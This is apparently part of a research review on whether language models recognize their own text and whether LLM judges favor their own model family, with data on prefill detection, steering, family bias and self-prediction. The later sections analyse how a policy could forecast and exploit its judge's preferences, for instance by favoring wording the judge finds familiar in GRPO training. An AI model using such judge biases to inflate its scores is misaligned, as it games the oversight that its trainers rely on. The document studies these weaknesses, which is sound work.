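G. and Lindsey then tested whether a model can report that someone else wrote part of its answer. They *prefilled* responses by writing the first few words and letting the model continue. For example, they asked Llama 3.1 70B to think of a food and started its answer with "Haggis is". After the model finished the answer, they asked whether anyone had prefilled it. On five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave the correct verdict a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

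Next, they replaced the model's stored representation of the question with one from a prompt specifically about haggis. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. The model had apparently been comparing its answer with what the question had led it to plan.

This check did not use the entropy and surprise signals. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions of those signals, the verdict stayed the same. The remaining part reproduced the full effect.

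*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes detecting a prefill when asked from drifting back toward the model's usual behavior without mentioning the prefill. Judging differs from both because the judge reads a finished answer that it did not plan, so it may not be able to use the same check.

### A direction that controls claims of authorship

Researchers can also change a model's claims about authorship by altering its activations. Ackerman and Panickssery found 290 pairs of texts in which Llama 3 8B had correctly claimed its own text and rejected a human's. They subtracted the average activations for the human texts from the average for Llama's texts. The difference is a *direction*, which they could add to the model's activations or remove from them. Adding it is called *steering*.

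Steering at the most effective strengths and layers made Llama claim to have written every text it read, including those by humans. Steering the opposite way made it deny writing any of them. Llama ordinarily attributed a passage about election lawsuits to a journalist, but under steering it answered, "I think that I wrote this!"

When the researchers removed the direction instead, Llama identified fewer than 30% of texts as its own, down from about 50%. They also added the direction to the activations for the text being read but not to those for the answer. This changed which of two texts Llama identified as its own, so the direction can affect how the model processes a text as well as how it answers.

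The direction could produce these results without identifying Llama's writing in particular. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while unpleasant or highly technical texts had the opposite effect. It may represent something like sounding like a chat assistant. The researchers built it by comparing Llama's text with human text, so it did not need to distinguish one assistant from another.

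Llama also made little use of perplexity. On the dataset where models continued a passage, Llama's own text had lower perplexity than the human text in 99% of pairs, so choosing the text with lower perplexity would have been right almost every time. But the correlation between perplexity and Llama's authorship judgments was at most 0.16 on any dataset.

### Marking a message by its place in a conversation

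A chat model might also track which messages are its own without relying on their style. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open models from 14 developers. It presented the same short descriptions as assistant messages, user messages or system messages (the developer's instructions).

In 13 of the models, the internal states clearly distinguished the assistant message from the other two messages. Seven of these 13 could also report that they had written the assistant message, but none of the other 12 models could. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

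Li and colleagues then edited a few directions per layer in six of the seven models. Giving an assistant message the values of a user message made the models stop claiming they had written it. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim user messages as their own, although the size of this effect varied a lot. The edits barely affected the models' ability to do arithmetic or find a number in the message.

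The models wrote none of these texts, so the study tests whether a model tracks a message's role, not whether it recognizes its own writing. A judge usually receives the policy's answer inside a user message, so marking by role would label the answer as someone else's, even if an identical model wrote it.

Self-recognition could matter more when the answer appears as the judge's own earlier turn. In the essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 inflated its scores only when author and judge shared a conversation history. The labels marking which turns were the model's own might have contributed to the inflation, but nobody has measured their effect in GPT-3.5.

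The marking can also depend on small details. Qwen3.8's chat template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. When the researchers removed it and let the model answer without reasoning, the probability of "you" fell from 0.79 to 0.10.

### Recognizing the Assistant

If a model recognizes its own writing, it may recognize only its default style. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries one at a time and asked whether it had written each one. The model gave a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and near zero for human summaries and famous passages. The 8B model separated them much less clearly.

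Llama has low entropy on famous passages because it has memorized them, but it still labeled them as not its own. Low entropy alone is therefore not enough to make it label a text as its own.

The study then told Llama to write summaries as 22 characters, including a librarian and a pirate. In its Assistant role, Llama gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written the librarian's summaries, but only 0.05 for the pirate's. Across the 22 characters, this probability tended to be lower when the Assistant's entropy on a text was much higher than the character's own entropy (a correlation of −0.81).

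When Llama judged authorship while playing a pirate or dragon, the best predictor of its answer was usually how its entropy in that role compared with the Assistant's on the same text. G. suggests that the model in effect tests whether its current character explains the text better than the Assistant does, but the evidence for this is only correlational.

Steering along an entropy direction lowered Llama's authorship claims from about 0.99 to about 0.05, both for its own summaries and for human ones. Authorship claims can therefore depend on the entropy signals, although prefill reports did not. The effect came mainly from steering the tokens before the summary, which suggests that the surrounding prompt strongly influences the claims.

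These results mean that sharing weights may not be enough for a judge to recognize the writing of a policy from its own family. The judge might not recognize an identical model's answer if a prompt or further training has changed its style, and it might mistake another company's answer for its own if that answer resembles the judge's default style.

### Would a model take a sibling's text for its own?

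To tell whether a model recognizes its own text or its family's style, researchers need to test it on its own text, a sibling model's text, and text from another family. Suppose a 7B model attributes to itself 80% of its own answers and 30% of an unrelated model's. If it also attributes to itself 80% of its 72B sibling's answers, it is recognizing the family's style, whereas a rate of 30% would mean it recognizes only its own text. Ideally, the texts should be similar in quality and length.

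The entropy experiments don't give separate results for text written by a sibling, meaning another model from the same family. The main comparison used one model per family. The comparison by size included smaller Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, but G. and Lindsey report only the average and range for other models' text. Davidson and colleagues did include siblings, such as three Claude 3 models, but the models they tested tended to pick the better answer whoever wrote it.

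There is some evidence that models confuse their own text with a relative's. In the persona study, Llama 3.1 70B was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries as that it had written its own. The base model is a close relative, though an ancestor rather than a sibling.

The evidence from perplexity is mixed. Llama 3 8B assigned lower perplexity to its own news summaries than to GPT-3.5's in 72% of pairs on CNN/DailyMail and 68% on XSUM. When its summaries were paired with those of Llama 2 13B, an older relative, its own had lower perplexity in 46% and 53% of pairs, so the two models' texts were about equally predictable to it. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, the figures were 56% and 76%, so by this measure that relative's text was about as unfamiliar to it as GPT-3.5's on XSUM.

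*Cognitive Surgery* comes closest to the comparison needed, and its results don't suggest that models find it especially hard to tell their own text from a relative's. Activations from Qwen3 8B distinguished its text from that of its DeepSeek-trained relative in 73.5% of cases, and from that of the unrelated Llama in 65.7%. DeepSeek's training may have changed the relative's style. If so, text from an ordinary larger sibling could be harder to tell apart.

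*Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) found that models were much better at identifying which model wrote a response when the writer belonged to their own family. Models could also produce this pattern by habitually guessing their own family. A GPT model that always answers "GPT" will identify every GPT response and miss all the others. This is a real possibility, given how often models credited text to GPT and Claude in the *Know Thyself?* tests. Even correctly naming a sibling's family is different from treating the sibling's text as one's own.

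An outside classifier can also detect family resemblance. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) identified models from sequences of integers they had produced. Across 51 models in 17 families, it named the right family 97.6% of the time from one answer. With four or five answers, it always named the right family but still confused some models within the same family. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) used ordinary text and could easily tell some models in the same family apart, but did only slightly better than chance on others. If a judge responds to a family's style, an unrelated forecaster with enough labeled examples could also learn to recognize that style.

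## Whether the preference extends to other models of the family

When a policy's judge is an earlier copy of it or another model from the same family, the judge's preference for its own text matters only if it extends to text from other models in the family. The judge could also prefer the family's text without self-preference being the cause, since these models often phrase things alike and make the same mistakes.

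The most careful measurement so far is the September 2026 study by Awuni and colleagues, which covers two sizes each of four open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from every family compared the responses of every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge in the main results scored its own output. The researchers left out a fifth family, Falcon, because its judge returned a tie 88.5% of the time.

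### Comparing judges instead of candidates

For each judge family *j* and candidate family *c*, the researchers calculated the average support *P*(*j*, *c*). A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and a tie or a verdict that changes with the order of the candidates as one half. The points in each comparison total 1, so each judge's support for the four families adds up to 2.

One way to measure bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 0.620 and the other families' an average of 0.460, a difference of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497 and the others 0.501. By this measure, the Qwen judge is strongly biased and the Yi judge is fair.

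But the other three judges also favored Qwen's responses, giving them 0.544 on average, compared with only 0.421 for Yi's. The Yi judge rated a weak candidate as average. Relative to the other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family by 7.6 points.

The algebra shows what went wrong. Support can be split into three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here *b* is how well a candidate family does with judges in general, and *γ* is the extra support that one particular judge gives it. The *b* values of the four families add up to zero, so the other three families average −*b*/3, and the same holds for a judge's *γ* values. Comparing candidates within one judge's verdicts therefore gives

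$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c\neq f}P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

which mixes the family's quality with the judge's bias. If we keep the candidate fixed and compare judges, every term contains the same *b*, and it cancels:

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

| Family | Support from own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Difference between candidates | Support from other judges | Difference between judges |
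|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

The difference between candidates correlates at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so it mostly measures which family writes better. The difference between judges correlates with overall strength at −0.24.

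The corrected lifts range from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and average 6.7 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.4). On average, a judge gave its own family 55.1% of the available support, so someone who always bet on the judge's own family would be right about 55% of the time, counting a flipped verdict as half right. This advantage is small for a forecaster but can matter on a leaderboard. In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular ranking based on an LLM judge, the median gap between neighboring models was 1.09 points.

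More than half of the verdicts flipped when the order changed, and those pairs add nothing to the lift. Among pairs with stable verdicts, the lift was 21.1 points. The researchers warn against treating this as the true effect, because many more of those pairs came from Qwen's judge than from Gemma's. For a pipeline that shows each pair once in a random order, the relevant figure is 6.7 points, which averages over both orders.

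### How well the result holds up

A judge might prefer its own family's responses because they are better in some way that the other judges miss. To test this, Awuni and colleagues had people compare 400 pairs of responses without knowing which models wrote them. The two annotators they retained agreed on 266 pairs, and 248 of those matched the judges' data. On those 248 pairs, the family effect was 0.370 in log-odds before the researchers controlled for the human verdicts and 0.382 afterward. The human verdicts predicted the judges' choices, so they contained information about quality, but they explained none of the family effect. Still, two annotators who agree on only two-thirds of the pairs will miss small differences in quality.

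The average lift was positive in all 72 variations of the analysis, but it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It also depends heavily on one judge, Qwen, and falls to 3.7 points when Qwen is excluded.

A further test shuffled the family labels, so that Qwen's judge might count as Yi's relative, for example. The real labels gave a higher lift than 96.2% of the shuffles. Four judges can be matched with four candidates in only 24 ways, so this is about the strongest result the test could give. The narrow confidence interval applies to new prompts with these four families, which are too few to predict much about a fifth.

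In another check, the four smaller judges scored the same responses at higher numerical precision, and the lift was 6.6 points. The researchers present this as a test of whether compressing the models had distorted the results, but it may also show whether judges favor their own text over text from another model in their family. The larger judges produced the main results and never scored their own output, so the smaller models presumably wrote the responses. If so, the smaller judges were scoring their own text and favored it no more than the larger judges in their family had. That would fit the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, where models seemed to favor answers from another model in their family nearly as much as their own.

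### How much of the effect is familiarity

Familiar wording could also explain a judge's preference for its own family, since the judges assigned about twice as much probability per token to text from their own family as to text from other families.

Awuni and colleagues used a regression to predict a judge's support from quality, length, style and whether the judge and candidate share a family. Sharing a family had a coefficient of 0.299, which multiplies the odds of support by about 1.35. When they added the difference in likelihood between the two responses, the coefficient fell by 61%, to 0.116, which multiplies the odds by about 1.12. The effect was still statistically significant.

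It is tempting to conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. The researchers say explicitly that it doesn't follow, for several reasons:

- *A common cause.* If a judge and its sibling share a false belief, the sibling's answer is both more probable to the judge and more convincing to it, even if the judge cares only about the facts.
- *Real quality.* Clear, well-organized text may be easier to predict, and the judge may be right to reward it.
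- *The regression itself.* In this kind of model, adding a variable can change the other coefficients even when it has no causal connection with them.

The remaining 39% is just as hard to interpret. The researchers measured likelihood only over the first 400 characters of each response, so any effect of familiar wording later in a response would count toward the remainder. They also controlled for style by comparing the overall meaning and tone of responses, which would miss habits such as hedging or using bulleted lists. Shared beliefs could also contribute, and so could recognition, which the study did not test. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change how predictable a response is to the judge without changing its quality.

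### The same judges on a different task

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, happened to test three of the same families at the same sizes. Their large judges compared pieces of writing advice, many of them written by smaller models from the judges' own families. Stahl et al. measured bias the same way, by subtracting the win rate that the other judges gave a family from the win rate its own judge gave it.

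| Judge and smaller sibling | General prompts | Story feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B and 8B | +3.4 points | +2.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B and 7B | +7.6 points | −2.8 points |

Qwen's judge was harsher on its sibling than the other judges were, so a judge that prefers its own family on one task may not do so on another. The comparison is limited because half of the small models' entries came from versions that the researchers had trained to give better feedback, and this training may have changed their style. Stahl and colleagues also give no margins of error, and some judges departed further from the consensus on unrelated families. Gemma's judge, for instance, gave Llama's feedback a win rate 5.1 points lower than the other judges did.

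Results for other families are also mixed. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and score one another's answers, and three trained people rated every answer. Their regression predicts a judge's score from the human score and the judge's general leniency, and it estimates separate bonuses for the judge's own answers and those of other models in its family. GPT and Claude judges gave other models in their family a bonus, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

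However, this regression does not control for how much the other judges liked the same answer. If GPT-4o's answers were good in ways that the human raters missed, that extra quality would appear as a bonus from GPT judges. The families that seemed biased also included some of the strongest models in the study, as one would expect if this were happening.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models that can read images write captions for 4,500 pictures and score all the captions, producing about 1.3 million scores. They adjusted the scores for each judge's leniency and each writer's average quality. Four of the models came from different projects but were each built on a Qwen language model. When one of these four judged another's captions, it showed a positive preference in nine of the 12 possible pairings. Of the 495 possible groups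 of four models, only one had a higher count.

The same study found strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers and different families. Something other than shared ancestry must therefore be able to produce this kind of preference.

### Judges favor models that make the same mistakes

A judge may favor any model whose answers resemble its own, and favor its siblings only because their answers tend to. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* by measuring how similar two models' answers are on multiple-choice questions.

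Raw agreement would be misleading, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If their answers are independent, both will be right 49% of the time and will pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so we expect them to agree on 52% of questions. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.

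The researchers gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro test, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judges. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

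Across all the models, the marks a judge gave had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to that judge. Much of this reflects accuracy, because accurate models tend to be more similar to a capable judge. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and it was generally weaker for the larger judges.

Goel and colleagues can't fully separate shared mistakes from shared wording, because models that make the same errors may also write alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) removes wording as a factor by using the judge's multiple-choice answers as the answer key. Judges still overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

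Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a weaker sibling gets 60 of those 80 right and the other 40 questions wrong. If 12 of the sibling's wrong answers match the judge's, the judge will mark 72 of its answers correct. An unrelated model with the same 60 right answers but only four shared mistakes will get 64. The judge sees only the chosen options, so the sibling's eight-point advantage cannot come from recognition or style.

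Shared mistakes are a good explanation for the preference on tests of knowledge, but a less convincing one for open-ended requests, like many of those in the four-family study, which may have no right answer.

### Judges favor models trained on a relative's text

A model can also pick up a judge's preferences from its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues trained copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then had these three teacher models judge the students against one another on 1,305 questions from two benchmarks, to test whether each teacher would favor its own student.

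The study's score measures how far a student's win rate when judged by its own teacher exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If two students each win 60% of the time when judged by their own teacher and 40% when judged by the other, the score is 20%. The score therefore combines the biases of two judges.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
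|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large when Gemini is involved and close to zero when it isn't, so training on a judge's output is evidently not enough by itself to produce it. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may have writing preferences too similar for either to favor its own student, which would fit the results on similarity.

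The researchers then changed how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Source of the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
| A close sibling of the judge, such as GPT-4o for GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
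| A more distant relative, such as GPT-4o for GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of copying, but it fell by more than half when another model from the same family replaced the judge. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are both OpenAI models, but only one noticeably favored GPT-4o's student. Part of the decline could be because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges with noisier verdicts.

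The judges didn't need to recognize their students' text to favor it. When Li and colleagues asked them to pick it out, their accuracy was between 29.8% and 53.2%, which the researchers describe as close to guessing. But a small classifier identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the teachers' habits had clearly left traces that the judges could respond to.

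Some of these traces are in style and layout. Stripping the style from the responses with Qwen3-8B cut the score for the GPT–Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. For the Llama–Gemini pair, the same changes cut the score only from 18.8% to about 14.5%, and changing the wording barely lowered it, to 18.2%. The rest of the preference may come from content, or from style that the rewriting did not remove.

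This could explain some family preferences, since developers often train new models on text from older or larger siblings. In the captioning study, the older model LLaVA-1.5 favored two of its successors. One had learned from LLaVA-1.5's training data, and the other partly from captions written by a model in the LLaVA line. It might also explain preferences between models from unrelated developers, if one model had trained on the other's output, but Koyama and colleagues could not check this for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 because the training data isn't public.

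### Do current frontier models favor their families?

Most of the families in these experiments are now old, and several recent studies that report "family" bias in frontier models pair each judge only with itself. One is *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children and uses Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After the researchers controlled for each judge's strictness and each model's overall failure rate, the odds that a judge would call a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's "family". A response with a 50% chance of rejection would have a 41% chance if it came from that family. But the only family responses counted appear to be the judge's own, so the result measures self-preference and doesn't show how Claude treats other Claude models.

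Two other studies of this kind found little self-preference. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, used Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick to score 25 models. Maverick seemed to favor itself at first because it scored all models leniently. After correcting for leniency, the three judges' bonuses for their own responses were +0.012, −0.004 and −0.009, all smaller in size than the typical random variation of 0.016.

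*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage, but on one of its two measures, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 each scored their own work higher than the other did. GPT-5.4 gave its own work 0.73 and Gemini gave it 0.67, while Gemini gave its own work 0.90 and GPT-5.4 gave it 0.85. These differences of five or six points are close to the average lift among the older open families. Both judges gave Claude's work 0.77. On the other measure, GPT-5.4 scored its own work lower than Gemini did.

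There is less evidence from real siblings. Pombal and colleagues calculated a separate ratio for siblings, leaving out the judge's own text, and found that family preference persisted on code and formatting tests with objective answers. Their judges included GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. But this ratio compares one judge's mistakes on *different* candidates, so unlike the four-family study, it doesn't correct for the possibility that GPT models' bugs are harder for every judge to spot.

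*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared two judges on the same responses. The judges labeled personality traits and did not rate quality. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge lowered the measured strength of traits in Gemini models by 0.025 and raised it in Claude models by 0.016, relative to GPT models. Both changes are in the direction expected from family bias, but they are tiny.

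The rankings by Ansari and colleagues are the best evidence that frontier models still favor other models from their own family, but they cover only medicine. Family preference probably still exists in current models, but its size is uncertain and seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the family. The figure of about seven points from older open models is a poor guide to any particular pair of newer models.

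Belonging to the same family may also predict shared mistakes less well than it used to. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same tendency among judges on RewardBench. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for frontier judges from different developers, 0.40 for different Gemini judges, and only 0.07 for a frontier judge paired with an older type of open judge. On that benchmark, another developer's frontier model shares about as many of a Gemini judge's mistakes as another Gemini model does, so a policy from the judge's own family may have no advantage in anticipating them.

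## How a policy could forecast its judge's scores

A judge's preferences give a policy inside knowledge only if the policy can anticipate them better than an outsider can. To see where such an advantage could come from, it helps to split the score that a judge *J* gives a response into parts:

$$S_J = q + \lambda\,\ell_J + \beta\,m_J + \varepsilon$$

*q* is the quality of the response, and $\ell_J$ is the judge's likelihood for it (the mean log-probability per token). The term $m_J$ is 1 if the judge attributes the text to itself and 0 if it doesn't, so β is a bonus for apparent authorship. The weight λ is how much familiar wording raises the score, and ε covers everything else, including chance. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, two equally good answers with likelihoods of −0.7 and −1.4 would score 1.2 points apart if the judge attributed only the more familiar one to itself.

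The equation is only an illustration. Real judges may not add these terms together, and the terms overlap, since clear writing is often both better and easier to predict.

A capable outsider can estimate quality at least as well as the policy can, so any inside knowledge the policy has must concern the other terms. Even ε may be partly predictable, because a model from the judge's family that shares its mistakes can predict some that look like noise to an outsider.

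### Three ways to make a forecast

Recognizing its own writing can help a policy predict which responses will get the authorship bonus. It doesn't need this skill to forecast the score of an answer it is about to write, because the author is already determined. Recognition helps only with unlabeled text, such as two finished answers from which the judge will pick one. Even then, the bonus depends on whether the judge identifies the text as its own. A 7B policy may correctly identify its own summary while its 72B judge attributes the summary to another model.

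If the judge rewards familiar wording, the policy can use its own likelihoods to estimate the judge's. The two are equal if the models are identical and read the text in the same context. If the models are siblings, the likelihoods are only similar. Awuni and colleagues' data don't show how similar, because the study measured likelihoods under the judges but not under the models that wrote the responses.

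Another practical obstacle is that a model may be unable to report its likelihood for a text when asked. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single feature. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences with its answers when asked which was better English. On the pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between probabilities and answers never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A policy may therefore write in its most probable style without being able to say how probable a finished text is.

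*Answering the judge's prompt.* The policy can also judge the response itself and report its own verdict as the forecast. It doesn't need to know what the judge likes, because any tastes and mistakes they share will also affect its own verdict. If the judge is an identical copy, this amounts to running the judge a second time, and only random variation between runs limits accuracy. Suppose the judge picks response A on 80% of its runs. A single run by a copy will match a single run by the judge with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A copy that runs the prompt many times and reports the more common verdict will be right 80% of the time.

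All three methods get worse as the judge becomes less like the policy:

| Difference between policy and judge | Recognizing its own text | Using its own likelihood | Answering the judge's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The judge may not take a sibling's text as its own | The two models' probabilities differ | A larger judge may catch mistakes that the policy misses |
| Later tuning | The judge's idea of its own style may have changed | Tuning shifts the probabilities | The judge may have learned different standards |
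| Prompt or rubric | A persona may change which texts the judge claims | The judge reads the text in another context, or its rubric outweighs wording | The policy answers the wrong question |

### What a 55% preference is worth to a forecaster

Judges in the four-family study gave their own family 55.1% support. Suppose we treat that figure as the chance that the family's response wins, ignoring that flipped verdicts count as half a win.

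The *Brier score* measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), averaged over many cases, so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who always gives the family's response a 55.1% chance scores

$$0.551\,(1-0.551)^2 + 0.449\,(0-0.551)^2 = 0.2474$$

That is an improvement of about 1%. By comparison, a forecaster who picks the winner 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence scores 0.21, which is 15 times as large a gain over a coin flip.

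The forecast of 55.1% doesn't require inside knowledge either. Anyone who knows which family wrote each response can make it.

Knowing the judge's likelihoods would add little in this data. In the regression by Awuni and colleagues that controls for quality and family, a response whose likelihood under the judge was one standard deviation higher than its rival's had about 15% better odds of support. That would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 53.6%. The English–Chinese comparisons of Zhou and colleagues imply accuracy well above that, at 60% to 63%, perhaps because language changes a text's perplexity much more than style does.

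Even a small preference can still be detected over enough comparisons. An observer would need about 750 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 55.1% preference from an even split, and a training run can easily include more than that.

### Why an equal bonus cancels in training

Some training methods remove an authorship bonus automatically. One of the most widely used is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy writes several responses to the same question, and the judge scores each one. GRPO then converts each score into an *advantage* by comparing it with the rest of the group:

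$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \text{mean}(S)}{\text{standard deviation}(S)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose one policy writes four responses, and the judge takes all of them as its own. Let λ be 1 and the bonus 0.5, and ignore the noise. The numbers are invented:

| Response | Quality | Judge's likelihood | Score without bonus | Score with bonus | Difference from group mean |
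|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.0 | −0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 7.0 | −1.3 | 5.7 | 6.2 | −0.4 |
| C | 6.6 | −0.6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| D | 7.4 | −1.2 | 6.2 | 6.7 | +0.1 |

The bonus raises every score and the group mean by 0.5, so it changes neither the differences in the last column nor the standard deviation. The differences in likelihood do not cancel, so training encourages A and discourages B even though they are equally good. D is the best response, but A's advantage is four times as large because its wording is more familiar to the judge.

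The bonus cancels only if every response gets the same one. If the judge attributed only A to itself, A would gain a further 0.375 points relative to the group mean. To use this, a policy would have to identify which of its drafts is most like the judge's writing, which is close to identifying the draft most familiar to the judge.

An equal bonus can also fail to cancel out when the judge only accepts or rejects answers, because it can change which wrong answers the judge accepts. With a cut-off of 6.4 in the example, only A passes without the bonus, and adding it lets C and D pass too.

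### Do models know their own behavior better than outsiders do?

When the judge is an identical copy of the policy, forecasting its verdict is a form of self-prediction. The best-known evidence that models have an advantage at this comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked models to predict properties of their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a response would be an even number or what its second character would be, without first writing out the response or any reasoning.

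The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behavior. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. If the examples contained everything useful for prediction, the two models should have predicted equally well. More training examples didn't close the gap.

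Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally simulate its response and then work out the property it was asked to predict. In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behavior with further training, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, as one would expect if it were simulating itself.

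The advantage did not extend to harder questions. Models did no better than a simple guess at predicting the length of their responses or the sentiment of a movie review they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user (76.5% against 74.5%).

This suggests that a policy might be able to predict an identical judge's bare verdict of "1" or "2", which is as short as the outputs in the successful tests. Predicting a judge that writes several paragraphs of reasoning first would probably be harder. Forecasting a score before writing the answer is harder still, because the policy would have to simulate both the answer and the judge's reading of it.

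Song and colleagues questioned whether the advantage came from introspection. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so each may predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than it resembles the other. The researchers therefore tested whether a model's answers about sentences matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a similar model, such as a copy trained from a different random start. Once they accounted for similarity, they found no special advantage for a model's own probabilities. Their models weren't trained to predict themselves, however, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

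In their grammar results, a model's answers correlated about as strongly with its relatives' probabilities as with its own, and the correlation was about 0.03 lower for unrelated models. Relatives may therefore have a slight advantage in predicting each other simply because they are alike, without any introspection.

Later tests have mostly found that models have no advantage, or an inconsistent one, in predicting themselves. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behavior. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* that a stronger Qwen model could predict Llama better than Llama could predict itself, although Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B had an advantage in predicting themselves on one task.

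Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on nine sets of behaviors. One was how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own rates, and the researchers measured how well the predictions tracked the actual rates across situations:

| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with actual behavior |
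|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |

The models seem to have a rough theory of how AI assistants behave, with little that is specific to themselves. An outsider could use the same theory to predict a judge. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions, but it also changed the behavior the model was predicting. A policy in training has a related problem, because it keeps changing even if its judge stays frozen, and its own reactions become a less reliable guide to the judge's.

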